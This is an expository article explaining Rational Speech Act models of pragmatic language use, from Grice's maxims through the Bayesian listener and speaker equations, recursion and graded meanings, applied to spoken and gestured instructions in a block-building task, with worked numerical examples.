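# Rational Speech Act models and their extension to instructions given in speech and gesture

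## What a listener infers beyond the words and gestures

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework is a family of probabilistic models of how people use language in context. In these models, a speaker chooses words by simulating how a listener would interpret them, and a listener interprets words by simulating the speaker who chose them. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the approach in 2012 for single words that pick out one object among a few. Researchers have recently extended it to instructions given in speech and gesture together, such as telling a partner how to build a block tower.

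In one step of that job, an Instructor (who explains the assembly) says "put it here" to a Builder (who carries it out) and points at a grid on the table. From the words alone, "it" could be any of several blocks within reach, and "here" could be any position on the grid. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a task of this kind on a grid of nine positions and gives "here" a probability of one ninth for each position until a gesture narrows it down. The psychologist Herbert Clark describes a similar case in a drugstore. He had put soap and shampoo on the counter while the clerk wasn't looking, and the clerk needed his pointing gesture to understand "these two things over here."

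When words leave open which object a speaker means, pointing often only narrows the options. Lücking, Pfeiffer and Rieser (2015), in *Pointing and reference reconsidered*, tracked people's movements in games where one player identified objects for another, and used the data to test the idea that a point picks out its object directly. The measurements went against that idea, especially for objects far from the pointer. Lücking and colleagues propose that listeners instead identify the object by a default inference.

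Listeners misjudge pointing gestures partly because they see them from a different angle than the speaker does. Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020), in *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, put 24 women into a virtual room where they sometimes pointed and sometimes judged where a figure was pointing, either through the figure's own eyes or from three and a half metres to its right. People who point tend to line up the fingertip with the eye and the target, but people watching from the side tend to extend the line of the arm, so they judge the target to be too high. Viewpoint mattered much more than whether the participant was pointing or judging. Krause and Herbort (2024), in *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, found that people also differ in where they think a gesture points. The screen in the 2020 experiment stood two metres from the pointer,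 so errors over a table-top grid are probably smaller, though a finger hovering between two squares raises the same problem.

A listener may have to infer even what kind of act a gesture is. In baseball legend, Babe Ruth raised his arm in the middle of a turn at bat and pointed to a particular place to announce the home run he was about to hit. *Pointing as Situated Practice* (2003) compares this with the account of Woody English, captain of the opposing team, who saw the same posture but maintained that Ruth was holding up two fingers for two strikes. Tomasello (2007) reviews a similar distinction in infants' pointing. A child may point to make an adult fetch something, or only to make the adult look at it.

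### Grice's cooperative speaker

The classic account of how listeners fill such gaps is the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice observed that a conversation is usually a joint effort, in which each party expects the other to contribute what their shared purpose requires at that point. He called this expectation the cooperative principle and listed more specific maxims under it: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear and brief.

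In Grice's best-known example, a driver standing by a stopped car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or that it sells petrol. But his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought both were at least possible, so the driver infers that he does. Grice coined the term implicature for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it. A conversational implicature is something the listener must assume the speaker thinks in order to keep believing that the speaker is cooperating. The speaker must also expect the listener to be able to work this out. Speakers can take back an implicature without contradicting themselves. For example, "Some of the students passed" suggests that not all of them did, but the speaker can add that in fact they all did.

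Requests work like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which is a question in form but which people answer by closing the door. Grice wanted to treat talking as one kind of purposive behaviour, and he meant the principle to apply to other kinds too. He pointed out that someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six". He also admitted that he had written his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that they needed widening to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", which is what an assembly instruction does.

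Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much. He thought extra information might only waste time, or it might mislead a listener into looking for a point behind it. An Instructor who says "on the middle square" and also points at it gives the same information twice, and on Grice's account it is unclear whether that is a fault.

Suppose the Builder in the grid example is already holding a red block when the Instructor says "put it here". A cooperative Instructor who wanted a different block would have mentioned it, so "it" is probably the red one. This reasoning follows Grice in considering what the speaker could have said instead, but his scheme has no clear place for the "probably". He conceded that several explanations may each preserve the assumption of cooperation, and that the implicature is then an open-ended "this or that or that", but he had no way of saying how much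 more likely one explanation was than another.

### From maxims to probabilities

Later theorists revised Grice's maxims or replaced them with their own principles. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), Goodman and Frank complain that such informal theories can predict only the direction of an effect, while the judgements that experimenters collect come in degrees. They had already proposed a remedy in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), where they attributed the shortage of numerical predictions to the difficulty of formalising "informativeness" and "common knowledge", and quantified both. They treated a word as more informative the more it narrowed down the objects in view. They measured common knowledge by telling people that a speaker had used an unfamiliar word for one of the objects and asking them to bet on which object it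 was.

The two numbers are linked because the speaker and listener model each other. Goodman and Frank illustrate this with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. A speaker says "my friend has glasses", and her only alternative is "my friend has a hat". Taken literally, her words fit two of the faces equally well. But if her friend wore the hat, mentioning it would have left only one candidate, so a listener who considers her choice favors the face with glasses only. The model calculates how strongly he should favor it, as a percentage for each face. Frank and Goodman compared percentages of this kind with the bets of online participants and found a close match.

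Game theorists already had models of signalling, and engineers had programs that generated descriptions of objects. Frank and Goodman combined ideas like these with Bayesian models of cognition, which treat understanding as revising probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The rule takes two inputs. The prior is the probability of each possible meaning before the message arrives. The likelihood is the probability that the speaker would have produced this very message, if that were the meaning. To get the posterior, the probability of each meaning after the message, the listener multiplies prior by likelihood and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. For the squares of the grid, with the upright bar read as "given":

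P(square | message) = P(message | square) × P(square) ÷ the sum of the same product over all nine squares

The likelihoods in this example are invented. The Instructor says "here" and points, and from where the Builder stands, the finger seems to point at the middle square. An Instructor who means the middle square makes a gesture that looks like this six times in ten. One who means the square to its right does so three times in ten, and one who means any other square never does.

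| Square | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1/9 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| Right of middle | 1/9 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| Each of the other seven | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Builder should favour the middle square by two to one. Now suppose that the tower has been growing towards the right, so before the Instructor points, the Builder gives the right-hand square a probability of 4/12 and each of the other eight squares 1/12. The same pointing gesture then yields 1/12 × 0.6 = 0.05 for the middle square and 4/12 × 0.3 = 0.10 for the right-hand square, so the Builder should now favour the right-hand square by two to one.

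The likelihoods in the table are assumed. RSA derives them from a model of the speaker, as the probability that someone who wanted to convey this meaning would choose this message over the others available. To score messages, Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, measure information by surprisal, which is −log *p* for an event of probability *p*. A word scores higher when the intended object is less surprising to a listener who has heard it.

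Surprisal uses the logarithm of a probability, rather than the probability itself, so that amounts of information can be added. If the Instructor says "middle row" and then "middle column", the first phrase narrows nine squares to three and the second narrows three to one. Each phrase triples the probability of the right square, so it seems fair to say that each gives the same amount of information and that together they give twice as much as either alone. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, because log 9 = log 3 + log 3. They also give zero surprisal to something the listener was already certain of, as one would want.

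With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and one bit corresponds to halving the possibilities. If the Instructor does mean the middle square, "here" on its own gives that square a probability of 1 in 9, a surprisal of about 3.2 bits. The pointing gesture in the table raises the probability to 2 in 3 and lowers the surprisal to about 0.6 bits, a reduction of about 2.6 bits. Many RSA models use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Very low probabilities produce high surprisal. If a message leaves the right square with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the surprisal is about 10 bits, and if it rules the square out, the surprisal is infinite.

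### Gestures and practical actions

The message in Bayes' rule can include gestures as well as words, and gestures carry meaning in several ways. Deictic gestures, or pointing, connect speech to something in the surroundings. Iconic gestures resemble what they stand for. Kelly (2024), in *Gesture*, gives the example of someone who mimes tying a shoe while explaining how to do it, and an Instructor may likewise trace the outline of a tower in the air. Kelly also lists beats, which are rhythmic movements that stress a word or phrase. Other gestures work by convention, much as words do, such as the baseball umpire's sign for "safe" that *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* cites.

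Kelly holds that the gestures people make while talking need the speech for their full meaning. That seems right for most of them, though speech can also depend on gesture. In a study of Lao speakers, Enfield (2007) treats speech and pointing as parts of a single "composite utterance" and finds that large, conspicuous pointing gestures often carry a main part of the message. Sometimes they carry it without speech, as when someone points to another person's keys.

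A practical action differs from all of these. *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math* distinguishes action from gesture by contact and effect. Someone can gesture about unscrewing a jar without touching one, but to actually unscrew it they have to grip the lid and turn it. Practical actions are still informative. If the Builder reaches for the green block, the Instructor learns which block comes next, even though the Builder was only fetching it. The Instructor can apply Bayes' rule here too, but the likelihood is now how probable the movement is if the Builder wants the block and takes a short path to it, rather than if the Builder wants to be understood.

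*People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that observers recognise a movement as communicative when it would make little sense as a practical one. Participants watched a moving dot, which they took to be a person walking, and rated whether the walker was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The further a path strayed from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed (a correlation of 0.80), and repeating the movement strengthened the impression. When the researchers drew borders that explained the detours, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. So the judgement depends on which practical goals could account for a movement, and not only on its shape. Practical and communicative movements can overlap, however. Clark (2005) counts some placements of objects as signals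 in their own right, and in a building task, setting down a block may both advance the work and send a message.

*Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (Bohn and Frank, 2025) directly tested whether listeners reason about gestures in the Gricean way. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One held a single toy, and the other held a toy of the same kind next to a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys and asked for one of them by a nonsense name. If it had wanted the kind of toy found on both tables, it could have made that clear by turning to the other table, so it presumably wanted the toy found on only one. Participants chose that toy about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about equally well (77% to 81%) when the animal pointed without speaking, or merely turned and looked. In every condition, on-screen text told participants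 that the animal wanted a toy, so the gesture only had to convey which one.

The inference also seems to depend on the turn being deliberate. When a tornado spun the animal around and set it down facing the table with two toys, participants chose at chance (53%, compared with 80% in the comparison condition). Two milder versions, in which a ringing bell or another animal's greeting prompted the turn, produced differences in the same direction, but these were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

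These experiments support the kind of reasoning that RSA formalises, but they leave open whether people choose and interpret messages in the proportions its equations predict. The answer could differ for speakers and listeners, since Goodman and Frank take RSA to capture what listeners assume about speakers, and treat how rational speakers really are as a separate question. It is also unclear whether the same equations cover speech and gesture together, when an Instructor has to decide how much to put into words and how much to convey by gesture.

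## How the model chooses and interprets a single utterance

The basic RSA equations cover a single utterance, often just one word, from a speaker who wants to convey one meaning out of a known set. They describe three simulated people. The literal listener (L0) keeps the meanings the utterance is true of and weights them by prior probability. The pragmatic speaker (S1) chooses an utterance by weighing how well it conveys the intended meaning to the literal listener against the effort of producing it. The pragmatic listener (L1) judges each meaning by how likely the pragmatic speaker would be to choose that utterance to convey it.

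L0(t | u) ∝ P(t) · [u is true of t]

U(u; t) = ln L0(t | u) − C(u)

S1(u | t) ∝ exp(α · U(u; t))

L1(t | u) ∝ S1(u | t) · P(t)

Here *t* is a meaning the speaker might have in mind, such as a particular object, and *u* is an utterance. P(t) is the prior probability of the meaning. The square bracket equals 1 if the utterance is true of *t* and 0 if it is false. U is the speaker's utility, ln is the natural logarithm, and C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which measures the effort of producing it. exp(x) is *e* raised to the power *x*, and α is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each result must still be divided by a total, as in Bayes' rule. That total is taken over meanings in the two listener equations and over utterances in the speaker equation.

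The equation for L1 is Bayes' rule, with S1(u | t) as the likelihood.

### Three objects and four words

The online textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* illustrates the equations with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose that the objects are equally likely in advance and that the words cost the same. The literal listener then divides his belief evenly among the objects that fit the word:

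| Word heard by L0 | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At α = 1 the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that L0 assigns to her object. If she means the blue circle, "circle" scores 1 and "blue" scores 1/2. Dividing by their total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. No single word identifies the blue square. "Blue" and "square" both score 1/2 for it, so she says each half the time. The probability of a word that is true of the target is inversely proportional to the number of objects the word fits, a rule Frank and Goodman call the size principle.

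| Word chosen by S1 (α = 1) | Means blue square | Means blue circle | Means green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "circle" | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", the "blue" row gives 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle. The equal priors cancel, and dividing by the total of 5/6 gives probabilities of 0.60 for the square and 0.40 for the circle. The literal listener considered them equally likely. The pragmatic listener favours the square because only a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available.

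A higher α strengthens this inference. The scores of 1/2 become (1/2)^α while the scores of 1 stay at 1, so the speaker now says "blue" for the blue circle with probability 1/(2^α + 1). She still says it half the time for the blue square, where her two options remain tied. Putting these into Bayes' rule gives

L1(blue square | "blue") = (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3)

At α = 1 the listener's probability for the blue square is 3/5, as before. At α = 4 the speaker says "blue" for the blue circle only one time in 17, and the listener's probability for the blue square rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

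If "circle" costs ln 2 (about 0.69) more than the other words, its utility for the blue circle drops from ln 1 = 0 to −ln 2. The utility of "blue" for the same object is ln(1/2), which is also −ln 2. "Circle" doubles the literal listener's probability for the right object, but the extra cost cancels that advantage. Whatever the value of α, the speaker therefore says "blue" half the time when she means the blue circle, as often as she does when she means the blue square. On hearing "blue", L1 now gives each object a probability of 0.50, just as L0 does. At a higher cost, L1 would start to favour the blue circle.

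Costs of this size occur in published models. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) sets the cost of an utterance to the logarithm of its length, so doubling the length adds ln 2 to the cost.

### False utterances and uncertain speakers

The logarithm prevents the speaker from saying anything false, however little effort it takes to say, as long as α is above zero. L0 gives a probability of zero to any object that the word is false of, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and exp(−∞) is zero. If utility were the plain probability, a false word would have a utility of zero, and at α = 1 a speaker who meant the blue circle would say "green" or "square" about 31% of the time.

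In *More on speaker utility*, Franke relates this to Grice's maxims. The infinite penalty corresponds to the maxim against saying what is false. Among true utterances, the speaker prefers the one that leads the listener to give the right meaning the highest probability, a version of the maxim to be informative. The cost term roughly corresponds to the maxim to be brief. The ban on false utterances is too strict for some purposes, so later versions of the model relax it with graded meanings, which return a value between 0 and 1.

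Franke also derives the logarithm from the more general goal of bringing the listener's beliefs as close as possible to the speaker's. He measures the distance between them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(speaker's probability ÷ listener's probability), weighted by the speaker's probabilities. If the speaker is certain of *t*, the divergence reduces to the surprisal, −ln L0(t | u), so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising informativeness.

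The general version also covers an uncertain speaker. Suppose she has seen that the object is blue but not its shape, and considers the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. "Circle" would be perfect if the object is the circle, but if it is the square, "circle" is false and has a utility of minus infinity, which makes its expected utility minus infinity too. The same is true of "square". Only "blue" has a finite expected utility, ln(1/2), so she says "blue" at any positive α. A listener who knows that she didn't see the shape should then no longer prefer the blue square.

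### The rationality parameter

As α approaches zero, differences in utility matter less, and the speaker comes closer to choosing evenly among the true words. At exactly zero, the formula is undefined for false words because it multiplies zero by minus infinity. The modeller has to decide whether false words stay excluded, in which case "blue" still narrows three objects to two, or whether the speaker picks any of the four words at random, in which case her word carries no information.

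As α approaches infinity, the speaker always picks the word with the highest utility, choosing with equal probability among any that tie. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, simulates this speaker with the same three objects. She always says "circle" for the blue circle, so a listener who hears "blue" becomes certain that she means the blue square. In a later post, Schwarz finds this unrealistic. He wouldn't be surprised to hear someone describe the blue circle as "blue", but he would find it very odd to hear "some students passed" from someone who knew that all of them had. A finite α allows the speaker to sometimes call the blue circle "blue", but using the same α for both cases has trouble explaining why "some students passed" seems so much worse.

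In the speaker equation above, α multiplies the whole utility, cost included. Some modellers apply it to informativeness alone:

S1(u | t) ∝ exp(α · ln L0(t | u) − C(u))

The two versions agree at α = 1 and differ at other values. If "circle" has an extra cost of ln 2 and α applies only to informativeness, raising α from 1 to 4 makes the advantage of "circle" in informativeness four times as large but leaves its cost unchanged, so the speaker again prefers "circle". The table gives the resulting probability of the blue square after "blue".

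| α | Equal costs | "Circle" costs ln 2 more, α on whole utility | "Circle" costs ln 2 more, α on informativeness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Franke, in *Utterance costs and utterance priors*, suggests that both versions may be right, for different kinds of preference. Length and difficulty of pronunciation are real costs, and a perfectly rational speaker would never choose the harder of two equally informative words, so α should apply to them. But a speaker may also habitually prefer one word without any objective reason. There is no reason for this habit to grow stronger as she becomes more rational, so α should not apply to it. Franke calls the distinction speculative, but it still matters when fitting the model to data, because the two versions make different predictions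 from the same measured cost whenever α is not 1.

### Where softmax comes from

The exponential in the speaker equation makes it a softmax choice, one in which each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility (here multiplied by α). This may look like an arbitrary way to add noise, but it is the exact solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose the speaker wants a high expected utility and also benefits from keeping her choices varied. For a fixed meaning *t*, she looks for the probabilities p(u) that maximise

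Σ p(u) · U(u; t) + H(p)/α, where H(p) = −Σ p(u) · ln p(u)

H is the entropy of her choices. It is zero if she always says the same word and reaches ln *n* if she uses *n* words equally often. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(u) to zero gives

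U(u; t) − (ln p(u) + 1)/α − λ = 0

and therefore

ln p(u) = α · U(u; t) − 1 − α · λ

The last two terms are the same for every word, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. This leaves the speaker equation, p(u) ∝ exp(α · U(u; t)). Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. Linglib, a library of linguistic theory for the proof checker Lean, includes this uniqueness result in *Softmax Optimality*.

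For the blue circle at α = 1 and equal costs, a speaker who always says "circle" has an expected utility of 0 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 0. A speaker who says "circle" or "blue" with equal probability has a total of −0.35 + 0.69 = 0.35 (added before rounding). The softmax speaker, who says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" otherwise, has the highest total of the three, −0.23 + 0.64 = 0.41.

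Theories of bounded rationality offer one explanation for why a speaker should benefit from variety, which is that choosing carefully takes effort. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), a decision-maker starts with a default habit and weighs the utility of departing from it against the information processing required. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives a formula for the best compromise, in which each action's probability is proportional to its habitual probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled utility. The agent follows its habit when the scale is zero and is perfectly rational when the scale is infinite. A habit of using all words equally often produces the ordinary RSA speaker. If some words come more readily than others, the formula produces Franke's second kind of preference, which α doesn't affect.

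On this account, α measures how much a speaker gains by choosing carefully relative to the effort this takes, not how intelligent she is. The derivation shows that softmax is the right formula if people trade off care against success in this way, but it doesn't show that they do.

### What deeper recursion optimises

L1 reasons about S1, who reasons about L0. The chain can continue with a speaker S2 who chooses words by their effect on L1, a listener L2 who reasons about S2, and so on. It can also start from a speaker who picks a true word at random. Schwarz found that, with the three objects and a strictly maximising speaker, both starting points lead to the same predictions after a few levels.

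With a finite α, extra levels change the probabilities. At α = 1 and equal costs, the listener's probability for the blue square after "blue" goes from 0.60 to 0.64 and then 0.65, and approaches 2/3. At α = 4, one more round takes it from 0.89 to above 0.999. One might expect further rounds always to improve communication, because each speaker tries to be understood and each listener interprets her as well as he can. Several researchers had conjectured this from simulations.

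Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that it isn't so. What the recursion improves is

G = H + α · E

where H is the entropy of the speaker's word choice for a given meaning, averaged over meanings, and E is the expected utility, averaged over meanings and words. This is the quantity from the softmax derivation, averaged over meanings and multiplied by α. Speaker and listener take turns maximising it. With the listener held fixed, the softmax speaker is the one who maximises G. With the speaker held fixed, H can't change, so the best listener is the one who maximises E, and that is the listener who uses Bayes' rule.

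So the listener's step never lowers expected utility, but the speaker's step may, because she can accept a loss in utility for a larger gain in entropy. G never falls and has an upper limit, so it must converge, though possibly to a local optimum rather than the global one.

The table illustrates the loss with two equally likely objects and two words with zero utterance cost. Each word fits one object to degree 0.9 and the other to degree 0.1, and α is 0.5. "Correct" means the word or object that fits better.

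| Pair | Speaker correct | Listener correct | Entropy H | Expected utility E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with L0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.562 | −0.655 | 0.235 |
| S1 with L1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.562 | −0.562 | 0.281 |
| S2 with L1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.657 | −0.690 | 0.312 |
| S2 with L2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.657 | −0.657 | 0.328 |

G rises at every step. Expected utility rises whenever the listener adjusts, but it drops when the speaker moves from S1 to S2, and L2 recovers only part of the loss. If the process continues, the speaker and listener end up using the words at random.

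A softmax speaker without costs raises the odds between the words to the power α each time it is applied. At α = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, then about 1.7 to 1, and eventually approach even. At α = 2, they become 81 to 1 and then 6,561 to 1. At α = 1, they don't change.

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal speaker conveys nothing when α is below 1 and uses a separate word for each meaning when α is above 1. Their proof assumes that the meanings are equally likely, there are as many words as meanings, the words cost the same, and no word is strictly false of anything. Words that are strictly false of some objects, like those in the three-object example, prevent the speaker from becoming completely uninformative. They suspect that earlier simulations missed the problem because they usually started with a speaker whose choices already varied widely.

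In the two-word example, *n* rounds of recursion at α are equivalent to one round at α^n. Deeper recursion can therefore substitute for a higher α, as is commonly assumed, but only when α is above 1. Below 1, more depth acts like a lower α. *RSA-Control* (2024), which uses an RSA model to steer text generation away from toxic language, reports an example of the substitution, in which a second-level speaker with α at 5 performed about as well as a first-level speaker with α at 20.

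Zaslavsky and colleagues read G as a principle of least effort, since a speaker who doesn't mind which word she uses puts less work into choosing. But because G rewards entropy, the speaker oddly varies her words even when repeating one would take just as little effort. When they added a word true of every object, like "friend" when all the candidates are friends, the RSA speaker at α = 0.5 spread her choices almost evenly over all the words instead of always using the new one.

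Their remedy comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message before the errors become too costly. In place of rewarding entropy, they penalise the mutual information between meanings and words, which is the average amount that a word reveals about the meaning. The speaker equation then becomes

S(u | t) ∝ S(u) · exp(α · U(u; t))

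where S(u) is how often the speaker used the word overall in the previous round. It works like the default habit in the bounded-rationality formula, except that it changes from round to round. A fixed cost can't reproduce it. With this equation, the speaker at α = 0.5 does say "friend" every time.

To see which version describes people better, they used data from an earlier online experiment with three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with a hat and glasses. Someone who hears "glasses" has to consider the unused word "hat", as in the example from Goodman and Frank. The ordinary model fitted best at α = 0.9 and one round of recursion, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual choices. The rate-distortion version fitted best at α = 1.2 and five rounds, with a correlation of 0.97. These correlations are too close to decide between the two versions.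 With three words and three faces, there are only nine probabilities to predict, and the literal meanings alone determine five of them. In nearly all cases, the fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse.

In their review, Goodman and Frank call the evidence that people reason beyond one round mixed. Participants in several experiments performed at chance when a puzzle required deeper reasoning, although one study found signs of it in about 15% of people. In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) found that logical reasoning and the ability to reason about other minds predict how well people do in such puzzles, while working memory does not. Her results also suggest that listeners reason less deeply when they think the speaker isn't competent or cooperative enough to make it worthwhile. If so, the depth of recursion depends on the particular speaker and listener and can't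 be a constant of the model.

### Where alternatives, costs and priors come from

The equations determine what a listener should conclude, given a list of possible utterances, a cost for each and a prior over meanings. They don't specify where these inputs come from, and small changes to the inputs can overturn the result.

The listener's interpretation depends on which other words the speaker could have used. If "circle" is unavailable, a speaker who means the blue circle has to say "blue", and the listener's probability for the blue square falls to 1/3 at every α. If "square" is unavailable instead, it rises to 0.75 at α = 1. Real speakers could also say "blue square" or "blue circle". Adding the three two-word descriptions at no extra cost reduces the probability of the blue square after "blue" from 0.89 to 0.65 at α = 4. With a cost of ln 2 for the second word, it is 0.86. An experimenter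 can settle which alternatives apply by telling participants which words are allowed, but nobody does this in ordinary conversation. Goodman and Frank list as an open question how people arrive at the alternatives, and whether grammar or the situation determines them.

Costs are hard to measure separately from α. The inference from "blue" to the blue square depends on α multiplied by the difference between ln 2 and the extra cost of "circle". A listener who gives the blue square a probability of 0.60 might therefore have a model with α = 1 and no extra cost, or one with α = 4 and an extra cost of about 0.52. His response to "square" would distinguish the two, because the competing word "green" has no extra cost. He would give the blue square 0.60 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. But this test works only if α is the same for both words and the researcher already knows which words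 carry a cost. Frank and Goodman avoided the issue by assuming equal costs for all their words, which they had roughly matched for complexity, and left the effect of cost to future work.

Frank and Goodman measured the prior because there is "no a priori method" for computing how salient an object is in a given situation. A modeller must also decide which of the simulated listeners use the prior. The equation at the start uses it for both L0 and L1. The textbook chapter recommends a uniform prior for L0 whenever the real one is uneven, which is also what Frank and Goodman used.

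The choice of prior for L0 can determine whether the model makes any pragmatic inference at all. Suppose the blue circle has a prior probability of 1/2 and the two squares 1/4 each, with α = 1 and equal costs. If L0 uses this prior, "blue" already identifies the blue circle fairly well, and the speaker says it 40% of the time for either blue object. L1 then gives the blue square a probability of 1/3, the same as L0 does. If L0 uses a uniform prior instead, L1 gives the blue square 0.43.

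Some evidence suggests that speakers reason this way only when they can see the possible interpretations. In *Limits to the Rational Production of Discourse Connectives*, Yung, Jungbluth and Demberg (2021) studied how people choose between words like "since", which can introduce either a reason or a starting time, and less ambiguous alternatives. When a game displayed the continuations the listener was choosing between, speakers avoided an ambiguous word more often if it fitted more than one of them, as RSA predicts. The effect disappeared when speakers had to work out what the listener might expect. The result may not carry over to building tasks, because a coherence relation such as cause or contrast is more abstract than an object on a table. In building tasks, both people can see the nine positions on the grid, though not the other gestures the Instructor could have made.

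## Meanings that hold by degree and vocabularies that partners must learn

In the basic equations, every word is either true or false of each object, and speaker and listener agree on which. Instructions given in speech and gesture often break both assumptions. A finger hovering between two squares fits both to some extent, and a Builder who hears the name "the gate" for the first time may have to guess which tower it stands for. Models of gesture therefore use graded meanings and allow partners to be unsure of each other's lexicon (the mapping from words or gestures to what they stand for). Both ideas come from earlier work on words.

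### Why speakers mention colours they don't need

Suppose three pins lie on a table: one small and blue, one big and blue, and one big and red. "The small pin" is enough to identify the small blue one, but people often say "the small blue pin". With true-or-false meanings, L0 gives the right pin a probability of 1 in either case, so "blue" adds no information and can only add a penalty for length. Without that penalty, the speaker is indifferent, and she would prefer the longer description only if it were penalized less than the shorter one.

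Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, keep the rest of the model and change only the meanings:

L0(t | u) ∝ P(t) · m(u, t)

The graded meaning m(u, t) replaces the bracketed term in the basic model. Each kind of adjective has a reliability *x*. If the word would ordinarily count as true of the object, m is *x*, and if not, m is 1 − *x*. When a speaker uses two adjectives, their values multiply. This is equivalent to keeping true-or-false meanings but letting them sometimes flip at random.

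With a reliability of 0.80 for size words and 0.99 for colour words, and equal priors, the three pins come out as follows.

| Object | "small" | "blue" | "small blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue (target) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.792 |
| Big blue | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.198 |
| Big red | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.99 | 0.992 |
| L0's probability for the target | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Adding "blue" to "small" now raises the probability of the target from 0.67 to 0.80. "Small" leaves some probability on both big pins, and "blue" removes almost all of the red one's share.

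If the same target lies beside a small red pin and a big red one, "blue" is enough to identify it, giving the target a probability of 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.980. Adding "small" raises this only to 0.792 ÷ (0.792 + 0.008 + 0.002), or 0.988, because "blue" already leaves little doubt. The redundant colour word adds ln(0.80/0.67), about 0.18, to the utility, while the redundant size word adds less than 0.01. If the model subtracts 0.05 for an extra adjective, the speaker will usually add the colour but leave out the size.

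The colours of the other objects matter too. Suppose the small blue pin has four big pins around it. "Small" alone gives it a probability of 0.50. If all four big pins are blue, adding "blue" does not change this. If two are red, adding "blue" raises the probability to 0.66, and if three are red, to 0.80. So the model predicts more redundant colour words in more varied scenes.

Graded meanings also make it possible for a speaker to use a false word. In the table, if she calls the big red pin "blue", L0 assigns that pin a probability of about 0.005. The utility is then −5.3 instead of minus infinity, so she would rarely say "blue" but could.

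Under these equations, a true adjective with a reliability above one half never lowers the probability of the target. Without a cost for extra words, speakers in the model would therefore use the redundant description at least as often as the minimal one, even when the redundant word was about size. Real speakers seldom add size, so the equations need a cost. Degen and colleagues argue that none is necessary, but the probabilities in their table don't follow from their printed equations. In the table, adding "big" to "red" lowers the probability of a big red pin from 0.57 to 0.52. These figures come from exponentiating each meaning value before dividing by the total, and the conclusion about cost may hold only for that version.

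### Experiments on redundant words

Degen and colleagues ran three experiments in which pairs of people played a reference game over the internet. Both players saw the same objects, but arranged differently. The speaker, who knew the target, could type any message into a chat box, and the listener clicked on an object. Both then learned whether he had chosen correctly.

The researchers recruited 58 pairs for the experiment on size and colour. Size alone identified the target in half of the relevant trials, and colour alone did in the other half. The target appeared with two to four other objects, and the researchers varied how many shared its redundant property. In 2,076 usable descriptions, speakers added unnecessary colours far more often than unnecessary sizes, a difference of 3.54 in log odds (an odds ratio of roughly 34). They added more of both as the scene grew more varied, though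 the effect was much larger for colour.

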